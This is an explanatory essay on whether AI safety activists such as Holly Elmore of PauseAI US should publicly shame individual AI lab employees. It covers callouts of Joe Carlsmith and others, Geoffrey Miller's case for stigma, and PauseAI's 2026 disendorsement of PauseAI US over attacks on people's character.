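# Should AI safety activists publicly criticize or shame individual employees of AI labs?

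## Who is criticizing lab employees, and what forms does the criticism take?

Some activists who want governments to slow or stop the development of advanced AI publicly criticize the people who build it, by name. These people work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The activists criticize ordinary staff as well as chief executives, and some of their harshest criticism is of people whose job is to make AI safer. Other activists with the same goal think this is unfair or hurts the cause. The hard cases involve rank-and-file employees, those who are neither founders nor senior executives.

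The question arises because many of these employees share the activists' fear that AI could cause human extinction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and explained why he was joining Anthropic anyway. Holly Elmore, who runs the activist group PauseAI US, condemned him for taking the job. She put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 to 60% in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Elmore and Carlsmith disagree about whether someone who thinks the risk is this high may work at an AI lab.

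Activists and lab staff often come from the same two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and the dangers of AI. Elmore recounts in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025) that she was an effective altruist organizer for a decade, at Harvard and then at the research group Rethink Priorities. She told Shapira that both communities hoped for a technical solution to the danger, and that the researchers who looked for one ended up working for the labs or depending on them for access to models.

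Lab jobs fall roughly into capabilities work, which makes AI models more powerful, and safety work, which aims to make them less dangerous. People who take safety jobs often argue that a concerned person does more good inside a frontier lab than outside it. Elmore rejects this argument even for safety staff. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira.

### The groups

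Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a pause on the development of the most powerful general AI systems, and it usually holds small, legal protests organized through national chapters. PauseAI's *About Us* lists a first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024, and a larger protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025.

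PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Elmore, started with protests at company buildings in San Francisco. Elmore told Shapira that it now focuses on getting constituents to talk to their elected representatives, and that she moved to Washington to be closer to that work. In 2026 the international body publicly broke with it, in part over attacks on people's character.

Stop AI is the most confrontational of the three. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protest, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI's best-known method is civil disobedience. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) describes members blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices and Reichstadter going on hunger strike outside an AI company's building.

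All three groups reject violence and threats. After a threat against OpenAI staff in November 2025, PauseAI US restated its commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law, Transformer reported. One of Stop AI's founders had allegedly made the threat, and the group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. In April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Stop AI said publicly that the suspect had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had received "a firm 'yes'", according to Goldman.

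These statements don't rule out insults on social media, which are neither violent nor illegal. PauseAI's own rule is stricter and covers words as well as actions: "We do not attack their character." Readers debated this passage in the comments under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026).

### From criticizing companies to demanding trials

The mildest form of pressure targets a company. When PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office in 2025, it accused the company of breaking its safety commitments and did not blame individual engineers.

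A callout is a public criticism that names an individual, and it can be limited to something the person did. Elmore's complaint about Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is mostly about his actions. Hubinger helped write Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments about how the company would handle increasingly dangerous models. Elmore told Shapira that Hubinger had argued to her for conditional commitments as the way to get a pause. She said Anthropic then dropped its commitments twice and he stayed. Readers can check those claims, and Hubinger can dispute them.

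Character criticism is a claim about what kind of person someone is. Elmore has called Amanda Askell "a bad person". Askell is the philosopher who leads the writing of the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. The underlying objection is to Askell's work, since Elmore thinks no single company has the right to write the values of a system that might one day hold great power over everyone. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US and has his own complaints about Askell's influence, did not accept this objection. He pointed out that Askell runs a team and can draw on other people's views. It helps to keep the two kinds of criticism apart, because people can argue about who should write such a document without judging Askell as a person.

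Stop AI has criticized people's character in person. Transformer reported that in February 2025 one of the group's protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and used an obscenity in calling the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "murderer". Shah is not a lab employee, but he chairs the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

Ostracism means refusing someone friendship, invitations or cooperation because of where they work. Elmore has said she will not go to parties where she would have to be nice to people from the labs.

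The most severe form of criticism is the demand for prosecution. In a blog post called "Holly's basilisk", Elmore asked lab employees to imagine a future in which the world has recognized the danger, stopped AI development, and put them on trial. Her model was the Nuremberg trials, which judged Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity, a category no law had defined beforehand. She told Shapira that it "would be just" to jail people for knowingly imposing the risk. She also ruled out vigilante justice, said she was not advocating executions, and accepted that a government might sensibly give up jail time in exchange for cooperation. She said she was not proposing a particular law and had written the post mainly so that employees would think about leaving. Shapira favored passing a law and punishing future violations.

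It is debatable whether prosecution should rank above ostracism. Prosecution gives the accused a chance to defend themselves, which people shunned at a party don't get. But prison is a heavier penalty than a lost friendship, and comparing lab employees to Nazi defendants passes judgment on them before any trial.

### How the norm of friendliness weakened

For years effective altruists treated lab employees, including those doing capabilities work, as ordinary members of the community. By 2022 some had begun to object. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked why they kept meeting capabilities researchers at social events when the community supposedly agreed that such work was about the worst thing a person could do. The contributor compared the work to lobbying for the nuclear arms industry and said there was a strong argument for ostracism.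 They seemed most bothered by the lack of any argument at all, having asked someone at a gathering about the ethics of selling AI and received little more than a shrug.

Commenters who replied argued for staying friendly. They said that capabilities jobs taught skills people could later use in safety work. They also said that concerned researchers had set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that the labs would have hired less careful people if those researchers had stayed away. They warned that shunning might turn AI researchers against the much smaller safety community. One commenter was comfortable criticizing big organizations in public but preferred to persuade individual researchers in private. The original critic was open to a compromise in which lab employees would earn the benefit of the doubt by making specific pledges.

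Four years after the exchange, one defender of the friendlier norm conceded that the critic had been "significantly closer to the correct position". The defender also raised a problem that neither had addressed at the time. Nobody had a clear way to tell safety research from capabilities research, so nobody could say with confidence whom to shun.

Elmore's break came in 2025, when she announced on the same forum that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving. She also said she would stop showing respect to what she called the "compromised friends" of effective altruists, and she told her readers they should be ashamed of their complicity. She did this partly to be consistent, because she had been telling people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within while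 she was trying to change effective altruism from within.

This considerably widened the target of criticism, from people who work at labs to people who stay on good terms with the labs. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a running thread on the forum, she wrote that the movement had a "serious courage problem" and described the fear she saw when its members considered going against AI companies. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she called work at an AI lab "evil". Some of those who objected agreed with her about AI. One reader of her announcement had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, and thought it unwise of her to write off people like that. Another cited a survey of forum users in which only 5% wanted to accelerate AI development. That figure doesn't fully answer her complaint, which was about people who fear the technology but remain friendly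 with its makers.

### The Carlsmith callout

Carlsmith had already stated the objections to his decision to join Anthropic when he was called out for it. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote about the risk of extinction from AI. On 3 November 2025 he published his explanation for leaving to help design Claude's constitution at Anthropic.

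Carlsmith joined a frontier lab mainly because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He wasn't confident of this, but found it plausible enough to try. He saw writing down how a very capable AI should behave as an unprecedented problem, part technical and part philosophical, that suited his training. He also wanted to see firsthand how a frontier lab works, having written about such companies from a distance.

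He raised a serious objection to the job itself, which was that most of the extinction risk probably comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, and better instructions do nothing about that. He gave the point some weight but answered that an AI could also do catastrophic harm by obeying badly chosen instructions, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. He also expected the content of the instructions to affect how well the company could get a model to follow them, and to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

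Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he judged that the useful things a safety-minded frontier lab can do, and outsiders cannot, outweigh the company's contribution to the race between labs. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he did not think his decision to work there depended on it, since a person can do good inside an institution that does harm overall. He gave Hubinger as one example of someone whose safety work at Anthropic seemed to him worthwhile and right. Some argue that concerned people should instead work on restraining AI development from outside. Carlsmith replied that restraint is extremely important, but that much of its value lies in giving safety researchers more time, and someone has to do that research. He added that a lab can itself support restraint by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

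He had less of an answer on some points. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he admitted he was accepting the downside of adding one more. He conceded that his colleagues and company shares might bias his judgment, and said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He had negotiated the freedom to write without approval on anything except his work for the company, and would treat losing the ability to speak publicly as a strong reason to quit.

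In the post, he wrote that Anthropic, the company he was joining, had "a serious chance" of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He argued that this did not mean Anthropic should shut down on its own in the world as it is, much less that nobody worried about AI should work there. He hoped to say so and leave if he came to think the job was a mistake.

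Elmore replied "Sellout" on the social network X. She also called the post "grade A cope", slang for an excuse people tell themselves.

She explained her reasons more fully to Shapira in 2026, when she said the episode had begun her "call-out phase". In her reading, Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, as if listing them made it all right. She "could not stand" seeing people congratulate him for that, and said that he, a moral philosopher, knew better. She also thought that hiring someone so well liked among effective altruists had made other Anthropic employees feel better about their own choice, so an attack on his decision also criticized theirs.

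Her summary of the post is unfair. Carlsmith gave reasons for going as well as against, and he answered most of the objections he raised. Her point about the applause is stronger. Being candid about a risk doesn't reduce it, and readers who admire the candour may forget to ask whether the arguments are sound. But calling him a "sellout" is a different criticism, because it implies that he traded his principles for some reward. In the interview she also guessed at his private motives, which outsiders have no good way to check.

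The journalist Mordechai Rorvig published an interview with Elmore in the online magazine *Foom* on 26 December 2025. Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* reproduces his account of the callout. Rorvig had at first felt that Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding because his reasoning seemed anguished, but Elmore's reply made him wonder whether he had been "overly forgiving". He found her perspective clarifying and thought it could help people test their own opinions, whether or not they shared hers.

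That is some evidence that a one-word insult can make an onlooker reconsider, but it is a single case, and Rorvig did not say that Carlsmith had chosen wrongly. The callout also did not make Carlsmith quit. Forethought's short biography, *Joe Carlsmith*, describes him as working at Anthropic on Claude's constitution.

Other critics asked Carlsmith questions he could answer. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the rationalist site LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking any Anthropic shares, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release and that conclusion could cost him a great deal of money. A reader of Elmore's newsletter, who thought Carlsmith's move was probably a mistake, asked her whether she had explained the word "sellout" anywhere. The same reader also complained that Carlsmith had not answered a question about why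 his name was missing from the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

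## What is the case for shaming individual employees, and how do critics answer it?

### Responsibility

The simplest argument for criticizing lab employees by name is that they are responsible for what they help build. Its premises are that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, that lab employees know this and help build it anyway, and that people who see someone knowingly do something terrible should say so. The conclusion is that others should publicly tell these employees that their work is wrong.

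The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller goes further in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people…* (2025), a LessWrong post. He wants critics to call both lab employees and their work evil, and he includes safety staff, whose work he dismisses as "safety-washing".

Some readers who agreed with Miller about the danger still wouldn't call lab employees evil. One, who writes as TsviBT, thought it fine to tell a researcher that their work is evil, but not that they are an evil person. He argued that calling someone evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Miller answered that safety experts had talked politely with AI developers for a decade and it hadn't worked. Another reader, who had protested outside the labs, believed that most employees of big AI companies were contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history".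 He still wouldn't call most of them evil, because he thought many would behave decently in other circumstances, and because you can't just say "oops" if the label turns out to be wrong. Miller called this a gentler euphemism, but accusing people of an atrocity is extremely harsh criticism, and it still leaves them the option of stopping.

Employees often reply that someone else would build the technology if they didn't. Elmore calls this the "Anthropic defense", comparing it to the Nuremberg plea of just following orders. She told Shapira that it excuses too much, because employees can imagine whatever alternative future makes their own job look good. In a LessWrong argument about Anthropic, one critic compared the defense to murder: if several people are planning to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. An opponent replied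 that refusing to commit a murder normally leaves the victim alive, whereas refusing to build AI may leave everyone facing the same danger from someone else. The critic did not accept that assumption, since governments could ban the largest training runs. The defense is weakest when it treats the race as inevitable, since activists are trying to change that.

The premise that employees know they are doing something deadly is also open to doubt. Matthew Barnett left the research group Epoch with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all ordinary work. Mechanize is not a frontier lab, but critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including Elmore, accused him of selling out. Barnett answered that faster AI progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that he saw no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. He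 probably didn't invent this view to excuse the company. In April 2024, a year before Mechanize existed, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that he was more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation.

One commenter pointed out that a sellout is someone who betrays their principles for convenience. Barnett was acting on his principles, so the word didn't fit unless he was lying about them. Other critics alleged that he had used research paid for by AI safety funders to start a company that speeds up AI. That would be a betrayal whatever he believed about AI risk, but Barnett said it was false and complained that nobody had offered evidence.

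A person can accept that AI poses a serious risk of extinction and still oppose slowing it down. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, calculated the tradeoff in the comments on Miller's plea. About 8% of people now alive will die in the next ten years, or a little under 1% a year. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and who expects AI to cure aging, should therefore accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. Habryka rejects this view because he also cares about future generations. Another commenter thought a delay of about ten years would probably make sense even on this view. Miller would rather spend the AI industry's money directly on research into aging.

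Employees who sincerely believe their work is not harmful can still bear some blame. A commenter called Drake, who does capabilities work at Anthropic, argued that taking a lab job is usually not a moral violation, because most employees don't expect the harms that activists expect. The protester replied that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owe something to its victims. Drake then conceded that it was reasonable to accuse many lab employees of negligence or willful ignorance, which is a serious charge but a different one from knowingly helping to kill everyone.

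### Status

Another argument for stigma is that it would slow AI development, regardless of what anyone deserves. Prestige helps frontier labs attract the talented researchers they need, and public disapproval would destroy that prestige, so fewer people would do the work. Miller made this case in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He predicted that researchers sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon the field if it became as stigmatized as white nationalism. He has since added that activists can make developers' jobs less admired, even though they can't take away the salaries.

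In his 2025 plea, he says stigmatized employees should first go through intense shame, ostracism and months of despair. He wants activists to then offer them redemption if they blow the whistle on their employers, tell the public what they saw, and join the campaign against superintelligence. The offer of redemption matters to his argument because people have less reason to quit if their critics will despise them anyway. It is less clear why the despair has to come first, and Elmore's standing offer to help lab employees leave doesn't require it.

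Some testimony supports Miller's view of how prestige works. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in reply to Elmore that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone. He added that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. But the approval that matters to lab employees is often that of their colleagues, and activists don't control what colleagues admire. A commenter called Knight told Miller that stigma only works on people who can't ignore it. Another commenter, Richard, called the plan an "impotent fantasy", because people who don't believe in the danger won't feel the shame. Boaz Barak, one of the intended targets, works on alignment (making AI do what people intend) at OpenAI. He doubted that the tactic would work, and said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk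 to the people who made them.

Stigma might also drive away the wrong people. Miller's prediction is about researchers who are sensitive to social pressure, and if they are also the more cautious ones, the labs would lose them first. It is hard to say how much their departure would slow AI. One LessWrong commenter argued that a few resignations could matter a great deal because small teams with unpopular ideas make many of the breakthroughs. Another had given up capabilities research about ten years earlier and couldn't tell whether quitting had made any difference.

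Miller points to the campaigns against slavery and landmines as proof that stigma can work. These examples persuaded Knight that the question is complicated, but he noted that campaigns against dangerous technologies have mostly targeted companies and leaders, and he called attacks on researchers "sort of untested". Miller also cites the movement against experiments on live animals, which is closer to the AI case because scientists did the experiments.

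### Consistency

Miller also thinks that activists undermine their own warnings by staying friendly with lab employees. He argues that ordinary people judge how serious a threat is partly by how others treat whoever is causing it. A parent whose children are in danger denounces the person responsible. If activists say that AI may kill everyone's children and then go to parties with its developers, the public will conclude that they don't mean it.

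Elmore applies the same reasoning to people outside the labs. She criticized Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, for gushing about Claude while warning about AI. Shapira asked why she hadn't criticized him too, since he praises Anthropic's coding tool and owns shares in companies such as Google that stand to profit from AI. Elmore disapproved of the investments. She thought his show differed from Mowshowitz's newsletter because it didn't cover new models in detail, but she acknowledged that knowing Shapira for a long time might have biased her. She also said she sometimes uses language models. If someone this committed has trouble saying where complicity begins, the public is unlikely to look closely at whom activists befriend.

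Miller's own evidence weakens his case for shaming. When Knight objected that calling people evil would harm a small movement, Miller replied that polls already show most people worrying about AI. Knight cited one in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. People evidently reached that view without seeing activists shun anyone. Knight also worried that the public looks to AI scientists to learn whether the danger is real, so making enemies of them would hurt the movement.

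The consistency argument gives activists a reason to show alarm, but they can do that by protesting or by saying plainly that the work is terrible, without judging anyone's character. Drake warned that calling lab employees evil would look dishonest to anyone who had met them.

### Bluntness

In June 2026 Elmore published two posts defending callouts. She described hesitating to correct the builders of dangerous AI as selling out the world for their comfort in the subtitle of "On callouts". In "On callouts pt 2" she wrote that everyone she had called out had made "a conscious deal with the devil".

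In the interview with Shapira, Elmore said that a lab employee who gets a polite question about the risks can reply that they have thought about AI safety for ten years, and then repeat the company's reasons for building AI. Harsh words, she said, hit "a sensitive place" and make the person look inward. She expects a good person to care more about the harm they might be doing than about the insult. She doesn't think she can wait for events to prove her right, because by then it may be too late.

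She has a point about prepared answers, but someone who has thought about a question for ten years may also have good answers, and an insult doesn't refute them.

In his reply, Shapira values Elmore telling someone that their new job might contribute to a disaster and that they should think again, but he objects when she guesses at hidden motives, as she did with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently joined OpenAI. He says that two people can behave the same way for opposite reasons, and that people don't fully understand their own motives. He thinks it is wrong to make such guesses in public even with a 1% chance of being mistaken. The guesses also anger people, who then miss the moral argument he thinks is worth hearing.

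Elmore answered that the AI industry depends on "the benefit of the doubt". She argues that people lie and companies misrepresent their intentions, so a rule against discussing motives, which she calls "toxic charity", helps them deceive others. She thinks it is legitimate to draw reasonable inferences about motives because they affect what people do to the rest of the world.

This answer conflates doubts about the technology with doubts about the person. Activists can refuse to assume that an AI model is safe and still assume that its makers mean what they say. There is also no good way to correct a wrong guess about motives. Elmore said that Ball would never admit she was right, so his denial could not change her mind.

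Elmore's own examples give mixed support to the claim that harsh words prompt reflection. The callout of Carlsmith made the journalist Mordechai Rorvig reconsider, though he was an onlooker. By her account, Mowshowitz dwelt on how unfair her criticism was and didn't seem to have reflected on it. She told Shapira that she says many things more angrily than necessary and hadn't calculated all her online remarks for effect. Chris Leong, who agreed with her that many people in AI governance lack courage, thought shouting works better when the speaker has sketched a clear and realistic path to follow. Without one, he expected it to cause strife for little gain.

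### Are safety staff fair targets?

If blame depends on what a person believes, safety staff deserve more of it than Barnett, because many of them think AI could kill everyone. One reader of Elmore's *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* (2025) thought the post was aimed at these people, who put the risk in double digits but still accept a lab's salary. They respond that they reduce the danger.

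In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Elmore told employees to quit even if they hoped to influence their company. She thinks the labs capture them, much as a bank might capture a regulator who has an office in the building and whose friends all work there. One forum reader restated her view as the hypotheses that people underestimate how much money and prestige sway them and overestimate their influence on others. Not everyone can influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them. That doesn't tell us which employees overestimate their influence, but it is a reason to take precautions. The reader suggested that employees live well below a lab salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave.

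Elmore also says that the labs silence their staff, and told Shapira that Anthropic makes employees sign agreements not to disparage it. Carlsmith says he negotiated broad freedom to write, so any such restriction does not bind everyone equally. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described a subtler pressure in a LessWrong debate. He said that large companies let employees give interviews if they trust them to be careful, and that those who cause trouble may lose permission. He admitted that listeners might draw wrong conclusions from what he leaves out, but accepted this because he thought his research and his influence on the company did more good. He also doubted that a ban on superintelligence was politically achievable, and asked critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that he was corrupt.

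His opponent in that debate, who had written a book in favor of a global ban, found this alarming. Policymakers look to lab scientists for signs of danger, and companies cite their safety research as a reason to let them continue. A researcher who sounds cheerful in public while privately fearing the worst may therefore help mislead people. This is the best objection to trying to influence labs from within, because it applies even if the research is good.

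Some lab employees do speak out: one capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote publicly that the world's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless" and that a decades-long moratorium would be a substantial improvement. The researcher regularly said such things inside the company with few social consequences, but did not expect the same tolerance at other labs.

Lab researchers have their own reasons for staying. Barak told Miller's readers that he works on alignment at OpenAI because he takes the risk very seriously. Drake believes that capabilities work at Anthropic lowers the risk of extinction on balance, but puts the chance that this is "a horrible mistake" at around 25%. Many researchers also feel that they must join a company to study the best models, since training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialized chips, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s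 insularity*, far more than a university can afford. But access varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics do, which weakens this justification for safety researchers who can't examine the most advanced models.

Elmore herself suspects that Anthropic makes some of its public statements, including ones about a possible pause, to reassure worried employees. She means this as a criticism, since a statement can calm people without changing anything. But if a company has to reassure its employees, they have at least a little influence over it.

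Shapira suggested they use this leverage openly. If he joined Anthropic, he would want to pin a message to his profile saying that he worked there and that somebody should stop the company. He thought prospective employees could band together, almost like a union, and refuse to join without such terms. He quoted a joke by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Wikipedia tries harder to get $25 from its readers than Anthropic does to tell the world that someone should stop it.

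Drake, whom activists would count among their targets, accepts that some conduct deserves condemnation, such as breaking commitments, taking a job that violates one's publicly stated principles, or hiding one's beliefs to win favor. By that standard, activists could fairly name a safety researcher who publicly played down a danger while privately fearing it, but they would need more evidence than the fact that the researcher works at a lab.

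## Why did PauseAI reject attacks on people's character?

PauseAI would let its members name a safety researcher who hides their fears from the public and say exactly what that researcher did wrong, but it would not want them to call the researcher a bad person. It gave this rule as one of its reasons for publicly disowning the leaders of PauseAI US in the summer of 2026.

### The split

PauseAI and PauseAI US shared a name and a goal, so outsiders had trouble telling them apart. PauseAI had listed PauseAI US among the national organizations in its network, each of which ran its own campaigns. Da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, instead called PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach" in their 2026 appeal for funding, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. People had been arguing widely about the US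 group's conduct, and one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this note was far from enough. The reader wanted PauseAI to be more candid about the groups' shared history while it was asking for money.

Fournes announced the break in an email to PauseAI's supporters. He wrote that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", though he hoped to keep working with American volunteers. He said PauseAI was happy to point out harmful actions, "but we condemn attacks on people's character".

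Elmore doesn't accept that her tone is the problem. Under the announcement, one reader quoted a passage she had written on X: "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique." She thinks people don't want to hear it because they are doing wrong. Another reader noted that Elmore presents her personal attacks as representing PauseAI US, which makes it hard to treat them as one member's opinions.

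Some replies suggest the confusion was hurting PauseAI. A British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought the whole movement endorsed Elmore's approach, and they were uncomfortable saying "I'm part of that". Another person had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the US group did. We can't tell from two anecdotes how many supporters PauseAI lost because of the association, and Elmore says callouts bring in donations and recruits.

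One commenter suspected that PauseAI adopted the rule because of money. The commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for a lot of AI safety work, had refused to fund advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence. The fund supposedly defined such calls so broadly that they included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. PauseAI had lived on about $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out in October 2026, so it had reason to worry about what funders thought. That worry might explain the rule's timing, but the rule could still be a good one.

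### PauseAI's reasons

The first reason Fournes gave in the email was that attacking people's character conflicts with nonviolence, both in principle and in its results. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written in response to the attacks on Sam Altman's home, states the principle more bluntly. It rejects personal attacks because "we believe this approach to be unethical", whether or not they help the cause, so proof that callouts work wouldn't be enough to change PauseAI's mind.

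The other reasons are strategic. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians already hear good arguments about AI risk but lack a political reason to act on them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They want a large, respectable movement to supply that support. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians notice movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Public feuds about who is a good person threaten a movement's appearance of worthiness and unity.

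They also borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought successful movements need people in several different roles. Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, while "change agents" organize ordinary citizens and win over the majority. PauseAI wants to be a change agent and fears losing credibility if the public mistakes it for a rebel. But da Rui and Fournes accept that radical activists have a useful part to play. That is a real concession to Elmore, since it leaves room for an abrasive group as long as it doesn't call itself PauseAI. (They do refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics they expect to undermine their own goals.)

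Fournes also wants to make it easy for people to change sides. He thinks the AI safety community is beginning to support a pause. PauseAI says its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry before leaving, so the people Elmore shames include the kind of people PauseAI recruits. More lab employees may be persuadable than activists assume. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signing a statement is a much smaller step than resigning, and asking for the tools to slow down is weaker than asking for a pause, but a movement that wants a treaty could still use these people as witnesses.

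Former employees may be even more useful. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fournes urged people in AI safety to drop their other work and contact journalists and politicians, because he thought the public debate was as open as it was ever likely to get (*Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*). This supports his view that people who leave are valuable, but it doesn't show whether courtesy or shame is better at getting them to leave.

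One critic was baffled by Fournes's remark that activists shouldn't vilify "the people we're trying to bring to the table". The critic wrote that lab staff should have one vote each on the future, like everyone else, and that a popular movement had no business offering them a special seat. Another reader guessed that Fournes hadn't meant a negotiating table, or people like Altman. But PauseAI says in describing its approach that it wants industry at the table alongside citizens, civil society and politicians, so the critic had understood the position correctly. Whether that position is a mistake depends on whether a pause needs the labs' cooperation or only a law they must obey.

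### Can activists condemn actions and leave character alone?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, called it "absurd" to treat attacks on character as a kind of violence. He argued that people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge one another's characters. He thought the AI safety movement's reluctance to judge character was one of the main mistakes that let others capture it. Oliver Habryka also thought the appeal to nonviolence made no sense.

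An insult can be cruel and unfair without being violent, and a group that doesn't distinguish insults from violence makes its promise of nonviolence less clear. PauseAI could still argue that vilifying people makes violence by others more likely, but it would need evidence of that effect.

Ngo's point about cooperation is harder for PauseAI to answer. Suppose a lab promises to stop if its models become too dangerous. Anyone deciding whether to rely on that promise has to judge the character of the people making it, because they need to know whether those people keep their word. Several readers added that actions are the best evidence of character, so it is odd to let activists criticize what people do but not draw conclusions about their character from it.

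One defender of PauseAI replied that actions do reveal something about a person, but activists still have to decide whether it is more productive to talk about the actions or the person. Another compared this to marriage counseling. A couple can often work through complaints about what one of them did, but the marriage rarely recovers once one spouse insists that the other has a bad character. The comparison fits an activist who hopes to win an employee over, but it fits less well if the activist is warning the public about someone, because then there is no relationship to save.

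PauseAI's own language also crosses into judging people's character. Da Rui and Fournes divide the people driving the AI race into those who feel trapped in it and those who are "just reckless" and willing to gamble everyone's lives. They would show the first group a way out and bind the second by treaty. To apply this distinction, an activist has to judge what sort of person they are dealing with. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described a protest video in which the crowd chanted that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were reckless. "Reckless" can describe a decision or a person, and in a chant it is usually unclear which is meant.

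One commenter on the announcement suggested a better rule, that organizations should state facts and individuals should draw conclusions about character. PauseAI could say that OpenAI's board had the power to fire Altman, used it, and ended up with Altman still in charge. It could say that Anthropic made a safety commitment and later backed away from it. A member could then say "I don't trust Sam Altman" in their own name. The commenter worried that many people would repeat an organization's verdict as a party line, though none of them can see into the person's mind. An organization also can't say what all its members think of someone without asking them.

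This proposal keeps the sensible part of PauseAI's rule and drops the claim about violence, but it works less well for leaders. When the head of a small group calls someone evil, readers will take that as the group's view, particularly if she tells them that she and the group are the same thing. Leaders would need to hold back more than ordinary members do.

Another commenter thought the problem with Elmore's attacks was that some were wrong. If an activist exaggerated the dangers of current AI models, the commenter argued, people would ask for accurate statements rather than ban dramatic ones. The commenter was replying to a man who works on AI safety and said Elmore had harassed him and compared him to a defender of slavery. Elmore and one of her supporters had both read the post that provoked her as friendly toward AI companies, but its author said it was a joke. Accuracy is the right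 standard, but if the author is telling the truth, two readers misread a short post, and Elmore had already made the slavery comparison. Activists who only quote what someone wrote have less to retract.

### Yudkowsky's objection

According to Elmore, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist community's founding writer, also dislikes callouts of lab employees. Her interview with Shapira is the only source for what he told her in private. She said he repeatedly compared the callouts to executing prisoners of war. She recalled answering, "They're not my prisoners," and telling him she was only making people feel ashamed of something they were actually doing. She said he also complained of a "woke dynamic" in which activists punish people who won't help them punish others. When she asked why he was so angry, he said he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement.

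If Elmore reported the comparison accurately, it may be about incentives, since soldiers have less reason to surrender to an army that kills prisoners. Elmore's answer is a good one for current employees, because someone still building AI hasn't surrendered. The comparison works better for people who have quit or who are quietly helping activists from inside the labs.

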